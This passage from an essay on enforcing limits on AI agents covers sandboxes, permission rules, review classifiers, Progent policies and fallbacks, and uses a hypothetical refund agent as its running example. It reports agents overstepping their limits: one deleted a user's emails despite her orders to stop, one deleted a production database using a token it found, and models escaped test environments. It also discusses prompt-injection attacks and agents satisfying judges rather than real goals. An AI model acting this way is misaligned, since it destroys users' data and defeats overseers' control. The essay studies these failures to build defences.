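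If half of the proposed changes were improvements and half were regressions, these figures mean the judge accepted 62% of the improvements and about 49% of the regressions, which is not much better than chance. The researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that a strong judge would close the gap, and they rejected it. They attribute the failure to the evaluator's source of information, not to the evaluator's quality. The experiment measured, in a testbed, how weak the link was, not how it changed. In a working loop, though, the agent builds on every change the judge accepts, so the errors can accumulate.

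*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that losses in true performance can accumulate even when every check works as designed. Suppose a program's true score is the number of problems it eventually solves, but the test waits only a fixed time for each answer. A new version passes only if it solves more problems within that time than the current one. The paper constructs a series of versions that all pass, while the measured score rises from 0 to *k* and the true score falls from 2*k* to *k*.

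With *k* = 10, for example, the first version might solve 20 problems, all too slowly for the test to count. Each new version speeds up one solution and loses the ability to solve another problem. After ten rounds, the program solves ten problems quickly and the other ten not at all. This involves no deception, and a test with a longer time limit would expose the decline. The proof shows only that such a series exists, not how often a real agent would follow one.

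Rewording the judge's instructions may not help much. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes six rounds of attempts to improve a judge on a benchmark of 54 directories. Changes to the content of its scoring guide in rounds two to five made no difference, and the only gain came from fixing the order in which the judge wrote its output. The paper concludes that an optimiser tends to satisfy a learnable signal instead of the real objective whenever the signal is easier to satisfy. It recommends using fixed, mechanical checks to control what the system accepts. An agent can't persuade a mechanical check, but the check may still measure the wrong thing. A payment system can enforce the $100 refund limit perfectly without stopping an agent from issuing a $300 voucher.

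### Getting used to the warning

Sometimes the measure works and people stop heeding it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle accident. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers had not expected hot gas to damage them. Engineers found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They analysed it and concluded that the seals could tolerate it, so the flights continued. As more damaged seals came back, engineers and managers expanded what they considered an acceptable risk, and every safe landing seemed to confirm their judgement. On a cold morning in January 1986, a joint failed shortly after launch, and all seven people aboard Challenger died.

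Vaughan argued that the people involved had mostly followed their organisation's procedures for judging risk, and had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. That makes the case more worrying for anyone who relies on procedures. Investigators looked at the case because it ended in disaster, so it has the same limitation as the accidents behind Rasmussen's model.

The shuttle programme's 24 safe landings before Challenger's last flight were weaker evidence of safety than they looked. If every flight had carried a 4% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been 0.96²⁴, or about 38%.

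The physical link between damaged seals and danger had not changed, so the seals were not a drifting measure by the definition above. At the shop, however, habituation can distort the figures. If the 1% ceiling counts only complaints that staff mark as serious, staff who see late refunds every day may stop marking complaints about them, and the recorded rate then stays level while the delays get longer.

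Staff aren't always wrong to relax. With a detector that raises about a hundred false alarms for every true one, they should learn that most alarms are harmless. They have a reason to raise the threshold if they investigated a sample of the alarms and found nothing wrong. Ignoring the alarms without a disaster gives them little more reason than the shuttle engineers had.

### Would more measures help?

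The shop could watch several measures in case one drifts. Suppose it adds star ratings and requests to speak to a manager. If each of the three measures misses 20% of serious problems and they fail independently, only 0.8% of serious problems (0.2³) will get past all three.

But all three measures depend on a harmed customer speaking up. Suppose half of each measure's misses happen because the customer tells no one. Then every measure misses the same 10% of serious problems. Adding more measures of the same kind won't catch those problems, but it will add false alarms. If ten measures each raise a false alarm on 1% of days, independently of one another, the shop gets at least one false alarm on nearly 10% of days.

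In the health-care study, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms on the same data to predict total costs, avoidable costs and flare-ups of chronic illness. The predictions were highly correlated, yet the Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% under the algorithm for total costs and 26.7% under the one for chronic illness. Adding a measure of illness revealed a difference that the cost figures didn't show. A second measure of cost would have been less useful, because a patient who can't get care generates neither kind of cost. Even a count of diagnosed illnesses leaves out people whom no doctor has examined.

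Automated judges can share blind spots in the same way. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* warns that shared training data may give evaluators correlated biases, in which case three language models that all approve a refund may provide little more evidence than one would. Manheim and Garrabrant note that several metrics together behave similarly to a single one. An agent that has to keep complaints, ratings and requests for a manager steady gains most from mistakes that affect none of them, such as mistakes with customers who stay quiet.

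Repeat purchases would be a better addition, since a customer who never complains may still take their business elsewhere. They are little help, though, in judging how the agent served people who were only going to buy once. Random audits also cover customers who don't complain, because a quiet customer's case is as likely to be selected as a vocal one's.

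## Enforcing limits from outside the agent

A random audit finds a wrong refund only after the money has gone. Preventing one requires a check that runs before the payment goes through and works whatever the agent remembers or intends. An instruction to the agent can't do that, because it works only if the agent keeps it in view, reads it correctly and acts on it. A limit binds the agent when a separate mechanism refuses any action that exceeds it. Steinder and Franke (2026) write in *Towards an Agent Operating System* that the platform "must enforce what the agent's prompts can only request".

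### The inbox deletion

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source program, to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to", according to her own account, which Willison (2026) reproduces. The agent began deleting emails anyway. Within three minutes she sent three orders to stop, but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and killed the processes, as Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports.

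Yue blamed compaction, in which the agent program replaces older parts of a session with a shorter version once the session outgrows the amount of text the model can take in at once. Her real inbox was big enough to trigger this, and she concluded that her instruction had been lost in the process. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the same workflow had run well for weeks on a test inbox. Those weeks had not tested whether the instruction would survive compaction.

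The agent gave a different explanation. Asked whether it remembered the instruction, it replied that it did and had violated it, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). A model's account of its own past actions is poor evidence, and this one may have been agreeing with an angry user. But it doesn't much matter which explanation is right, because the agent's job was to read emails and make suggestions. It could have done all of that with access that allowed reading but not deleting, and Yue would then have lost no email, whether the agent forgot the instruction or disobeyed it.

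Afterwards, the agent said it had written the approval rule into its memory as a hard rule. The rule may survive the next compaction, but it is still text that the agent has to read and obey.

### The reference monitor and least privilege

Computer security has had a standard for binding limits since Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force. A reference monitor is the component that decides whether a program may use a file, a connection or anything else under protection. It has to meet three conditions:

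- every request passes through it;
- the programs it controls cannot alter it;
- it is small enough for people to verify that it works.

The payment system's $100 check can meet all three. It is a single comparison, the agent can't edit it, and every refund goes through it. But if vouchers go through a marketing system that checks nothing, some requests bypass the monitor. If the agent's account can also change the shop's settings, the agent can alter the limit. And if the shop replaces the comparison with a language model that judges whether a refund seems reasonable, nobody can verify the check any more, and the shop can only measure how often it errs.

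A reference monitor enforces whatever policy it has, including a bad one. Under the principle of least privilege, the policy should give each program and each user only the access that the job requires. The classic source is Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The principle helps against mistakes that nobody foresaw, because nobody has to write a rule against an action the agent has no means of taking. The refund agent needs to look up the order it is handling and refund that order. It doesn't need to export the customer list, so the shop shouldn't give it a way to.

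### Knight Capital's unconnected limit

A limit can also exist outside the agent and still bind nothing. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost over $460 million because of a fault in the software that sent its orders to the exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US securities regulator's settlement order, describes what happened. (Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.)

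A technician had installed new code on seven of eight servers but missed the eighth. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that switched it on. The old function was supposed to stop sending orders once it had filled a customer's request, but Knight had moved the part that kept count in 2005 and never retested the rest. When the market opened, the server began sending orders for requests it had already filled. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer requests into 4 million trades.

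The unexplained positions built up in an account with a limit of $2 million. By the end, Knight held unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. At the average pace, the total would have passed $2 million in under a second.

The $2 million limit had no effect because Knight had not connected it to any control that could stop orders. Its main monitoring tool showed positions after the trades had taken place, raised no alerts and didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them. Senior staff saw the account growing at the opening but couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from, and the orders continued while they searched. In one attempted repair, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off the old function there too.

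One of Knight's trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit. The firm had no similar control between its router and the market, where comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones would have exposed the fault. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million in the agency's first case under its market access rule.

### Files and networks: the sandbox

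Coding agents run commands on developers' own machines, so their makers have had to build several layers of enforcement. Anthropic has described the layers around its agent, Claude Code, in some detail.

The innermost layer is the sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that it uses operating system features, bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS, to restrict the commands the agent runs. A command can read and write files in the agent's working folder but can't modify files elsewhere. Its internet traffic must go through a proxy, a program that relays it only to approved servers. The same restrictions apply to any script or program the command starts, so the agent can't avoid them by writing a program to act for it.

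Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs both a network limit and a file limit. Without the network limit, a hijacked agent could send out private files, and without the file limit, it could tamper with the system and regain network access. If sandboxing each command isn't enough, the developer can run the whole agent in a separate virtual machine.

This comes close to meeting Anderson's conditions, but only for the traffic it covers. According to the explainer *Claude Code Sandboxing*, the sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start, while permission rules govern the agent's other tools, such as connections to outside services. A refund agent that paid customers through an outside service would get little protection from a sandbox on its own computer.

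A sandbox also depends on its configuration. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that in summer 2026 models got out of several companies' test environments, in some cases through an unintended opening such as a configuration error. Even a correctly configured sandbox controls only what an agent can reach, so a rule that permits a server permits whatever that server will accept. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised some of its designs after failures along network paths it had permitted, but that the company still argues for fixed limits on files, network and execution over reliance on prompts or the model's own safeguards.

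### Tools: allow, ask and deny

Permission rules determine which tool calls the agent may attempt. Each rule names a tool, often with a pattern for its arguments, and marks matching calls as allow, ask or deny. A developer might allow a code formatter, require approval before the agent publishes anything, and deny access to a folder of passwords.

These rules can be much finer than a sandbox because they can distinguish two uses of the same tool, but they can also be far too broad. A rule that allows any Python program allows nearly anything a computer can do, and many users write such rules to avoid constant prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that the agent's automatic mode therefore ignores overly broad rules, but that any list of them will be incomplete.

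### Credentials: the PocketOS deletion

An agent that contacts an outside service has to show a credential, such as a token, which is a string of characters that works like a key. The service then decides what the token's holder may do. On 24 April 2026 PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses, lost its production database because a token had too much access.

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* is the founder Crane's account of the incident. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It looked for a token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web domains, but it could also delete volumes. The volume held the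 live database, and the agent deleted it in nine seconds.

The agent's instructions included rules against destructive actions. The rule it quoted afterwards was about commands in git, a version-control program, so it restricted particular commands more clearly than the damage they could do. The agent still counted the deletion as a violation. Crane wrote that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing."

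Railway's system enforced its rules and worked as a reference monitor. The request passed through its check, the token was valid, and the agent had altered nothing. The fault was that the token permitted too much.

The two companies disagree about whose fault that was. Crane wrote that every Railway token was in effect all-powerful. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replied for Railway that tokens could be limited to one workspace, project or environment, but conceded that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Even these narrower tokens might not have helped, because they mainly limit where changes can be made rather than which operations are allowed. Crane needed a token for web domains, which probably belonged to the live site, and a token limited to the live environment could presumably still delete the live database. The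 task called for a token that could change domains but not delete anything.

Railway recovered the data a few days later, and Railway (2026) now holds volumes deleted this way for 48 hours before erasing them.

### Automated review of single actions

None of these layers takes into account what the user wanted. Anthropic's automatic mode, which became the default on most Claude Code plans in August 2026, adds a layer that is meant to. File reads and searches run without review. Edits inside the project do too, because version control can undo them. A second language model, called the classifier, reviews most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, before they run.

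The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or its tool results. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't argue the classifier into a bad decision. It removed the tool results because attackers can plant instructions in them. The classifier works in two stages. A quick yes-or-no filter errs towards blocking, and the same model then reconsiders whatever the filter flagged, reasoning step by step.

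| Anthropic's test set | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions: wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions beyond what the user authorized: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reconsideration removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the number of real overreaches it lets through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, one user said "Clean up the PR", and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

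Later figures are better, though they come from different tests. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier blocked 89% of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands. Apollo Research, a safety company, wrote artificial attacks against it. Anthropic used some of them to improve the classifier, whose miss rate across the full set then fell from 12% to 7%. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much worse result for an early version, which missed 81% of risky actions in 128 scenarios. The testers made the scenarios deliberately ambiguous, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary work. They also found that many of the risky changes were file edits that never reached the classifier, so improving the classifier alone would not have caught them.

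OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar mode called Auto-review. Anthropic commissioned a test in which Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material the agents would read. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attacks succeeded when Codex had full access and 5.83% when Auto-review was on. (OpenAI updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.) No attack succeeded against three Claude models in automatic mode, but only about one in a thousand succeeded with the mode off. The test is therefore decent evidence that Auto-review helped Codex, but it provides very little evidence about what Anthropic's classifier adds.

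An automated reviewer doesn't meet Anderson's standard for a reference monitor, because some actions skip it and nobody can verify a large language model the way they can verify a check against a $100 limit. Anthropic does list some categories of action, such as sending secrets to outside services, that the classifier should never approve, whatever the user has said.

### What each layer can express

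| Layer | What its limits can refer to | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Files, folders and network addresses | What happens to data at a permitted address |
| Permission rules | Tools and patterns in their arguments | Why the agent is making the call |
| Credentials | Accounts, projects, sometimes operations | Whether this use belongs to the task |
| Automated review | The request and the action, in ordinary language | Nothing in principle, but its judgements are unreliable |

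The layers that people can verify have the least information about the purpose of an agent's actions, and I don't think better engineering of those layers will change that.

An action's consequences are just as hard to capture. Steinder and Franke point out that no existing operating-system abstraction classifies actions as reversible or irreversible, or requires higher authorization for irreversible ones. An operating system treats deleting a scratch file and deleting the only copy of a database as the same operation.

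Developers can sometimes get round this by turning a consequence into a fact that a rule can check. For example, code that is routinely published to a team's private store would leak if it went to a public one, so Anthropic's software now looks up whether the destination is public before the classifier decides. Similarly, no limit on the amount will catch the shop's $90 refund to a customer who has already had a replacement, but the payment system could look up whether a replacement was sent and refuse the refund.

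### Progent: rules written for each task

A fixed set of permissions has to cover every task the agent might get, so it allows more than almost any single task needs. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system that writes a new policy for each task. A language model reads the user's request and writes rules for which tools the agent may call and with what arguments. Ordinary software then checks every tool call against these rules and blocks any call that no rule allows.

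The agent often learns what it needs only as it works, so the model can propose changes to the policy. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A change from P to P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that the new policy allows nothing the old one didn't. Any other change counts as an expansion and needs approval. An SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions of this kind, makes the comparison, so an attacker who fools the language model still can't widen the agent's permissions unnoticed.

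Suppose the policy for one case allows refunds of up to $60 on order 4471. Lowering the cap to $40 is automatic, but raising it to $80 needs approval. Switching the policy to order 4472 also needs approval, even if the cap stays at $60, because the new policy would allow a refund that the old one blocked.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel and office work, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB. The agents completed about as many of their legitimate tasks as before.

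These results don't test the guarantee, though. The system approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user, so the low figures mainly show that the model wrote good policies. On AgentDojo, the initial policy without updates brought successful attacks down to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. The agents ran on GPT-4o, which is now old, and far fewer attacks succeeded against some newer models even with no added defense.

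*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its policies, and that people make mistakes when they write them. Progent also can't stop harm done through permitted calls, such as a $60 refund to a customer who isn't owed one. Its conditions apply only to the arguments of a single call, so the payment system would still have to enforce the shop's $10,000 daily limit. Both benchmarks involve attackers, but the agents in AuthorizationBench overstepped more often under benign pressure. Progent should block some of those violations too, since its checks don't depend on the agent's motives, but these experiments didn't measure that.

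### Does strict enforcement make agents useless?

Agents are valuable largely because they find routes that nobody planned, and a system that blocks everything unplanned could remove that value. Anthropic concedes that its own sandbox has part of this problem, since each new capability needs configuring and tasks that need the network or the wider machine break the isolation. Steinder and Franke add that nobody can fully declare an agent's permissions in advance if it discovers services as it works.

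Coarse limits do block a lot of legitimate work. One of the defences that Shi and colleagues compared with Progent removed whole tools that a task didn't seem to need, without checking the arguments passed to them. It blocked more legitimate work than Progent's finer rules and stopped fewer attacks, so the problem on these benchmarks was crude enforcement more than strict enforcement. But the benchmark tasks are short and well defined, and a week-long project would probably have many more needs that nobody had predicted.

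A firm boundary can also give an agent more freedom inside it. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, because a command that can't reach anything important doesn't need a person's approval. At business customers that adopted automatic mode, developers who used it submitted about 25% more code changes than others. This is weaker evidence, since the keenest developers may have been the first to switch it on.

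The harm from a wrong block depends on what happens next. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, the refund agent's 10,000 daily actions would produce 40 wrong blocks. If each one ended the case, the shop would soon turn the check off. Claude Code instead gives the agent the reason for the block and lets it look for a safer way, so a wrong block usually leads to one retry.

Better models don't yet look like an alternative to enforcement. SmarterArticles reports zero correlation between completing tasks and exceeding authorization across the 24 configurations in AuthorizationBench, so the more capable agents were no better at staying within their authority. Some requests for wider permission will be legitimate, and no fixed rule can pick those out. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, the legitimate requests all fell within the 6% of policy updates that the solver held back for approval, so someone has to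 review those updates.

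## Stopping, asking and handing over

At an envelope exit, a system can stop, ask or hand over. Stopping means taking no further action or carrying out a short routine that ends in a safe state, such as parking a car. Asking means proposing an action, waiting for an answer and then carrying on with the job. Progent asks when it sends a person requests for wider permissions. Handing over means that a person takes on the whole job.

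Stopping works only if doing nothing is safe, asking works only if the person can judge the proposed action, and handing over works only if the person can take control in time. The refund agent's envelope specifies only that the agent "hands over to a person", not who that is, what they can see, or what happens if 500 cases reach them in one afternoon.

### The Cruise car that pulled over

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped within two seconds. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, dragging her roughly 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieced together this timeline from two investigations commissioned by Cruise.

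The car had more than one way of stopping, and it used the wrong one. According to Cruise, it pulled over instead of making an emergency stop because it misclassified the collision as a side impact. A map error contributed, because the car did not register that it was already in the outermost lane. The investigators identified no hardware or software failure. The fallback worked as designed but acted on incorrect information about what had happened.

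Any system that chooses between fallbacks needs an accurate picture of the situation to choose well, but it may need a fallback because its picture is wrong. The Cruise car stopped after 20 feet only because a wheel began to slip, which it treated as a problem with its own movement. Otherwise it could have continued for up to 100 feet. It never identified the woman underneath, although a side camera showed her legs throughout.

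Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already moving. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them, and that no car should move after a collision until it has located everyone nearby. He adds that the industry's term "minimal risk condition" means only a stable stop, which need not be the least risky option. He suspects that public anger about Cruise cars blocking streets had encouraged the company to make them clear the road quickly, which is plausible, though he offers no evidence from inside the company.

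### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before crossing. They got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But so many requests came in at once that some answers were late, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams.

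SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, though this probably counts stops rather than separate cars. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters heading to two fires, one at the substation. The city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and emergency staff once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

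One car waiting at a junction for a minute does little harm, so the assumption behind this fallback held on ordinary days. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment, and it says they worked in smaller outages. They failed when a large part of the fleet needed help at once for the same reason. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars.

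Smith is more critical of the cars in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He argues that pausing in a live lane, where a human driver wouldn't, should not count as a minimal risk condition. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so remote staff may have needed to free them in a particular order. If the power cut had also taken down the mobile networks, the cars could have had no remote help.

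Queues of this kind get out of hand abruptly. Suppose one employee answers the refund agent's questions and takes a minute over each on average, which allows up to 60 an hour. In the standard model of a queue with random arrivals and random answering times, the average time from question to answer is

W = 1 / (60 − λ) hours

where λ is the number of questions arriving per hour. The wait is 6 minutes at 50 questions an hour, 20 minutes at 57 and a full hour at 59. Above 60, the backlog grows for as long as the surge lasts. If a faulty product feed produces 150 questions an hour for two hours, the employee ends up about 180 questions behind, and the last customer waits three hours. When questions return to 50 an hour, clearing the backlog takes another 18 hours. A shop that plans its staffing around the average day will be caught out, because envelope exits tend to come in clusters.

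Waymo's main remedy was to tell its cars about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", which presumably means they ask less often and the queue is shorter. The 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars can usually manage alone, although Waymo hasn't said how many needed confirmation. It also declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote operators it has for each car, so outsiders can't work out how large an emergency it could handle.

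Because the Cruise car wrongly moved and many of the Waymo cars wrongly stayed put, a general rule in favour of either waiting or clearing the road would have fixed one case and made the other worse. I think a waiting rule needs a time limit and a default action if nobody answers, and that default should depend on why the car is waiting. After a collision, the car should stay where it is however long the answer takes, unless staying is plainly more dangerous than moving. At a dark junction, it should eventually cross when the way is clear.

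### Can the person judge?

Prompt answers help only if they are right. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, travel and money. The tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

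One group approved or denied every action. For another group, a language model reviewed the actions and passed the doubtful ones to the participants. The remaining participants wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approval of every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
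|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when asked about overreach | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, user-written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action, and 14.5 points less than automated review. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

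The rules had little effect because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then usually said yes when the assistant asked. Of the 148 overreach actions that went through in this group, participants approved 133, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. "Never" rules blocked every overreach action they covered, but they also blocked 11 actions that the tasks required.

In the automated-review group, the model detected all seven overreach actions and passed them to every participant, but people still approved nearly half of them. A better detector could not have helped this group.

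People with standing rules saw fewer prompts than people who were asked about every action, yet they approved more overreach, so tiredness from too many prompts is a poor explanation for their careless approvals. Part of the difference comes from selection, since anyone who chose "never" for an action saw no prompts for it. But even if every action blocked by a "never" rule counted as a refusal, their approval rate would still be 58%. People who have written rules may assume that whatever reaches them has already passed a check, though the study didn't test this.

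It is also debatable whether these approvals were mistakes. A person who agrees to buy $12 travel insurance has authorized the purchase, even if it wasn't part of the original task. Yan's "overreach" means going beyond the task, and a user may welcome some of it. But this doesn't explain all the approvals. Before the simulation, participants said how they would want an assistant to handle some of the same actions. In 56 cases, a participant had said "never" to an action that their rule later sent to a prompt, and in 24 of those they approved it. They may have changed their minds for good reasons, but a prompt evidently gives weak protection to a preference the same person stated minutes earlier.

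No real money or data was at stake, and the session took about 11 minutes. The four categories were broad, which may have made "ask" look like the only sensible choice. The designs also differed in several ways at once, so the study can't show that writing the rules yourself causes worse protection. Yan assigned some late recruits only to the rules group, but the gaps were, if anything, larger among participants recruited earlier. Staff who handle refunds might judge better than these volunteers, or they might approve even more freely after handling many requests.

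### Does the agent ask?

A user can refuse an action only if the agent asks first. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios, each with a user's instruction and one proposed action. The model had to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. In one scenario, the user wants generated files cleared out of a downloads folder, and the proposed action moves a picture to the trash, where the user can restore it. A second scenario is identical except that the action deletes the picture permanently.

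The models then worked through 48 of the scenarios as tasks, using simulated tools. They could ask the user a question at any time, but every model asked less often than it had when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgements but asked the user a question in 4.2% of its task runs. It also agreed most often with the human annotators about what to do. A shop that tested it by describing refunds and asking what it would do could get excellent answers and still end up with an agent that hardly ever asks while working.

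Pochampally can't say what causes the gap. It may be that a working model has to think of the action on its own, or that nothing in the task mentions permission. The scenarios are also artificial, and the three students who labelled them agreed only moderately. But Pochampally measures the gap by comparing each model with itself, so it doesn't depend on the labels.

Models do much better with explicit rules for when to ask. The three models tested made the right choice between 97.3% and 100% of the time when a written policy settled each case, and all their errors were unnecessary questions. So "ask when the customer has already had a replacement" is probably a safer instruction than "ask when in doubt", although it covers only the cases that somebody thought to list.

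The wording of an agent's question also affects whether it acts on the answer. Pochampally answered the working models' questions with a plain "Yes, go ahead with that action." The model went ahead 97.5% of the time when it had simply asked for permission, 65.0% when it had offered an alternative, and 33.3% when it had asked about timing. If the refund agent asks "Shall I pay this now or wait for the warehouse?", a hurried "yes" doesn't tell it which to do.

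AuthorizationBench provides some evidence that asking helps. Zhang and colleagues found that agents exceeded their authorization in 14.0% of runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of runs in which they didn't. After adjusting for model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task, the odds of overstepping were about 40% lower when the agent had consulted the user. This association doesn't prove that asking prevented overstepping, because some tasks may make the limit easier to notice, and an agent that notices it is likely both to ask and to hold back.

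The simulated user in that benchmark also refused every forbidden action the agent proposed. Yan's participants approved between 40% and 67% of the overreach they were asked about, so the benefit could well be smaller with real people.

Asking stops a bad action only if the agent asks and the person then refuses:

Pr(stopped) = Pr(agent asks) × Pr(person refuses, given that the agent asks)

Suppose the refund agent asks staff to review 80 of every 100 wrong refunds, and they reject 60% of those. Staff stop 48 and approve 32, and the agent pays the other 20 without asking. The shop therefore pays 52 wrong refunds, but if it excludes approved payments when it counts the agent's errors, it will find only 20.

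### Air France 447

When an agent hands over control, it no longer has to describe one action well, but the person has to understand the whole situation. On the night of 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. A few minutes after the captain went to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected.

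The aircraft's flight computers also switched from "normal law" to "alternate law". In normal law, they prevent a pilot from raising the nose so far that the wings stall. Alternate law lacks that protection, so the co-pilots took control of an aircraft that was easier to stall than it had been a second before. The times below come from the French investigators' report, BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

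| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | A co-pilot takes control and soon pulls the nose up |
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 46 seconds | A continuous stall warning begins |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns; the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone on board |

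The original fault was brief, and the three airspeed displays agreed again about a minute after the autopilot disconnected. By then the stall warning was sounding and the pilot was still pulling the nose up. Around the time the captain came back, the airspeed readings became invalid again. The warning depended on those readings, so it stopped even though the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot later pushed the nose down, which was the right thing to do, the readings returned and the warning started again.

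The crew appeared to meet every condition for a handover. They were in their seats and qualified, and one of them took control immediately. Training records in BEA's report show that both co-pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed within the previous six months. But they did not understand what had gone wrong. In a passage quoted by Flight Safety Foundation, the investigators attributed the pilot's excessive inputs to startle and emotional shock at the disconnection. A handover therefore has to allow time for the person to understand the problem, which may take much longer than reaching the controls.

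Keeping the automation in charge could also have been dangerous, because it had just rejected its own airspeed data. In 2018 and 2019, a flight-control system acting on false data from a faulty sensor pushed two Boeing 737 MAX airliners into fatal dives. Crews routinely take over from autopilots without trouble, so one crash can't show how often handovers fail. But this crash does show how one fault can remove both the automation and the protections against human error just when the person most needs those protections.

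### Fallbacks for the refund agent

Stopping is easier for the refund agent than for a car or an airliner, because little gets worse while a customer waits a day for $60. The agent can stop safely as long as it does so between transactions. If it has cancelled an order but not yet returned the money, a sudden stop leaves the customer with neither the order nor the money. The payment system should finish or reverse any half-done transaction without relying on the agent, because the fault may be in the agent's records.

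Asking staff is sound if they can see what they need to judge the case, including earlier replacements, and have time to look. The agent should ask a yes-or-no question and treat silence as a no, since money is hard to get back once paid. For reversible steps, Yan suggests a short countdown, after which the action goes ahead unless the user cancels it. That would suit reserving a replacement item. To check whether staff are really judging requests, the shop can slip in some that they should refuse and count how many they approve.

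Handing over is sound if someone with the right skills is on duty, gets the full history of the case and has enough time to read it. The limits that protect the shop should apply to that person as well. If the payment system checks for duplicates only when the agent issues a refund, a rushed employee who takes over a confusing case loses that check when they're most likely to need it.

Different edges of the same envelope need different fallbacks.

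| Edge | Fallback | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A customer is owed $130 | Ask | Staff can check the order, and a day's delay does little harm |
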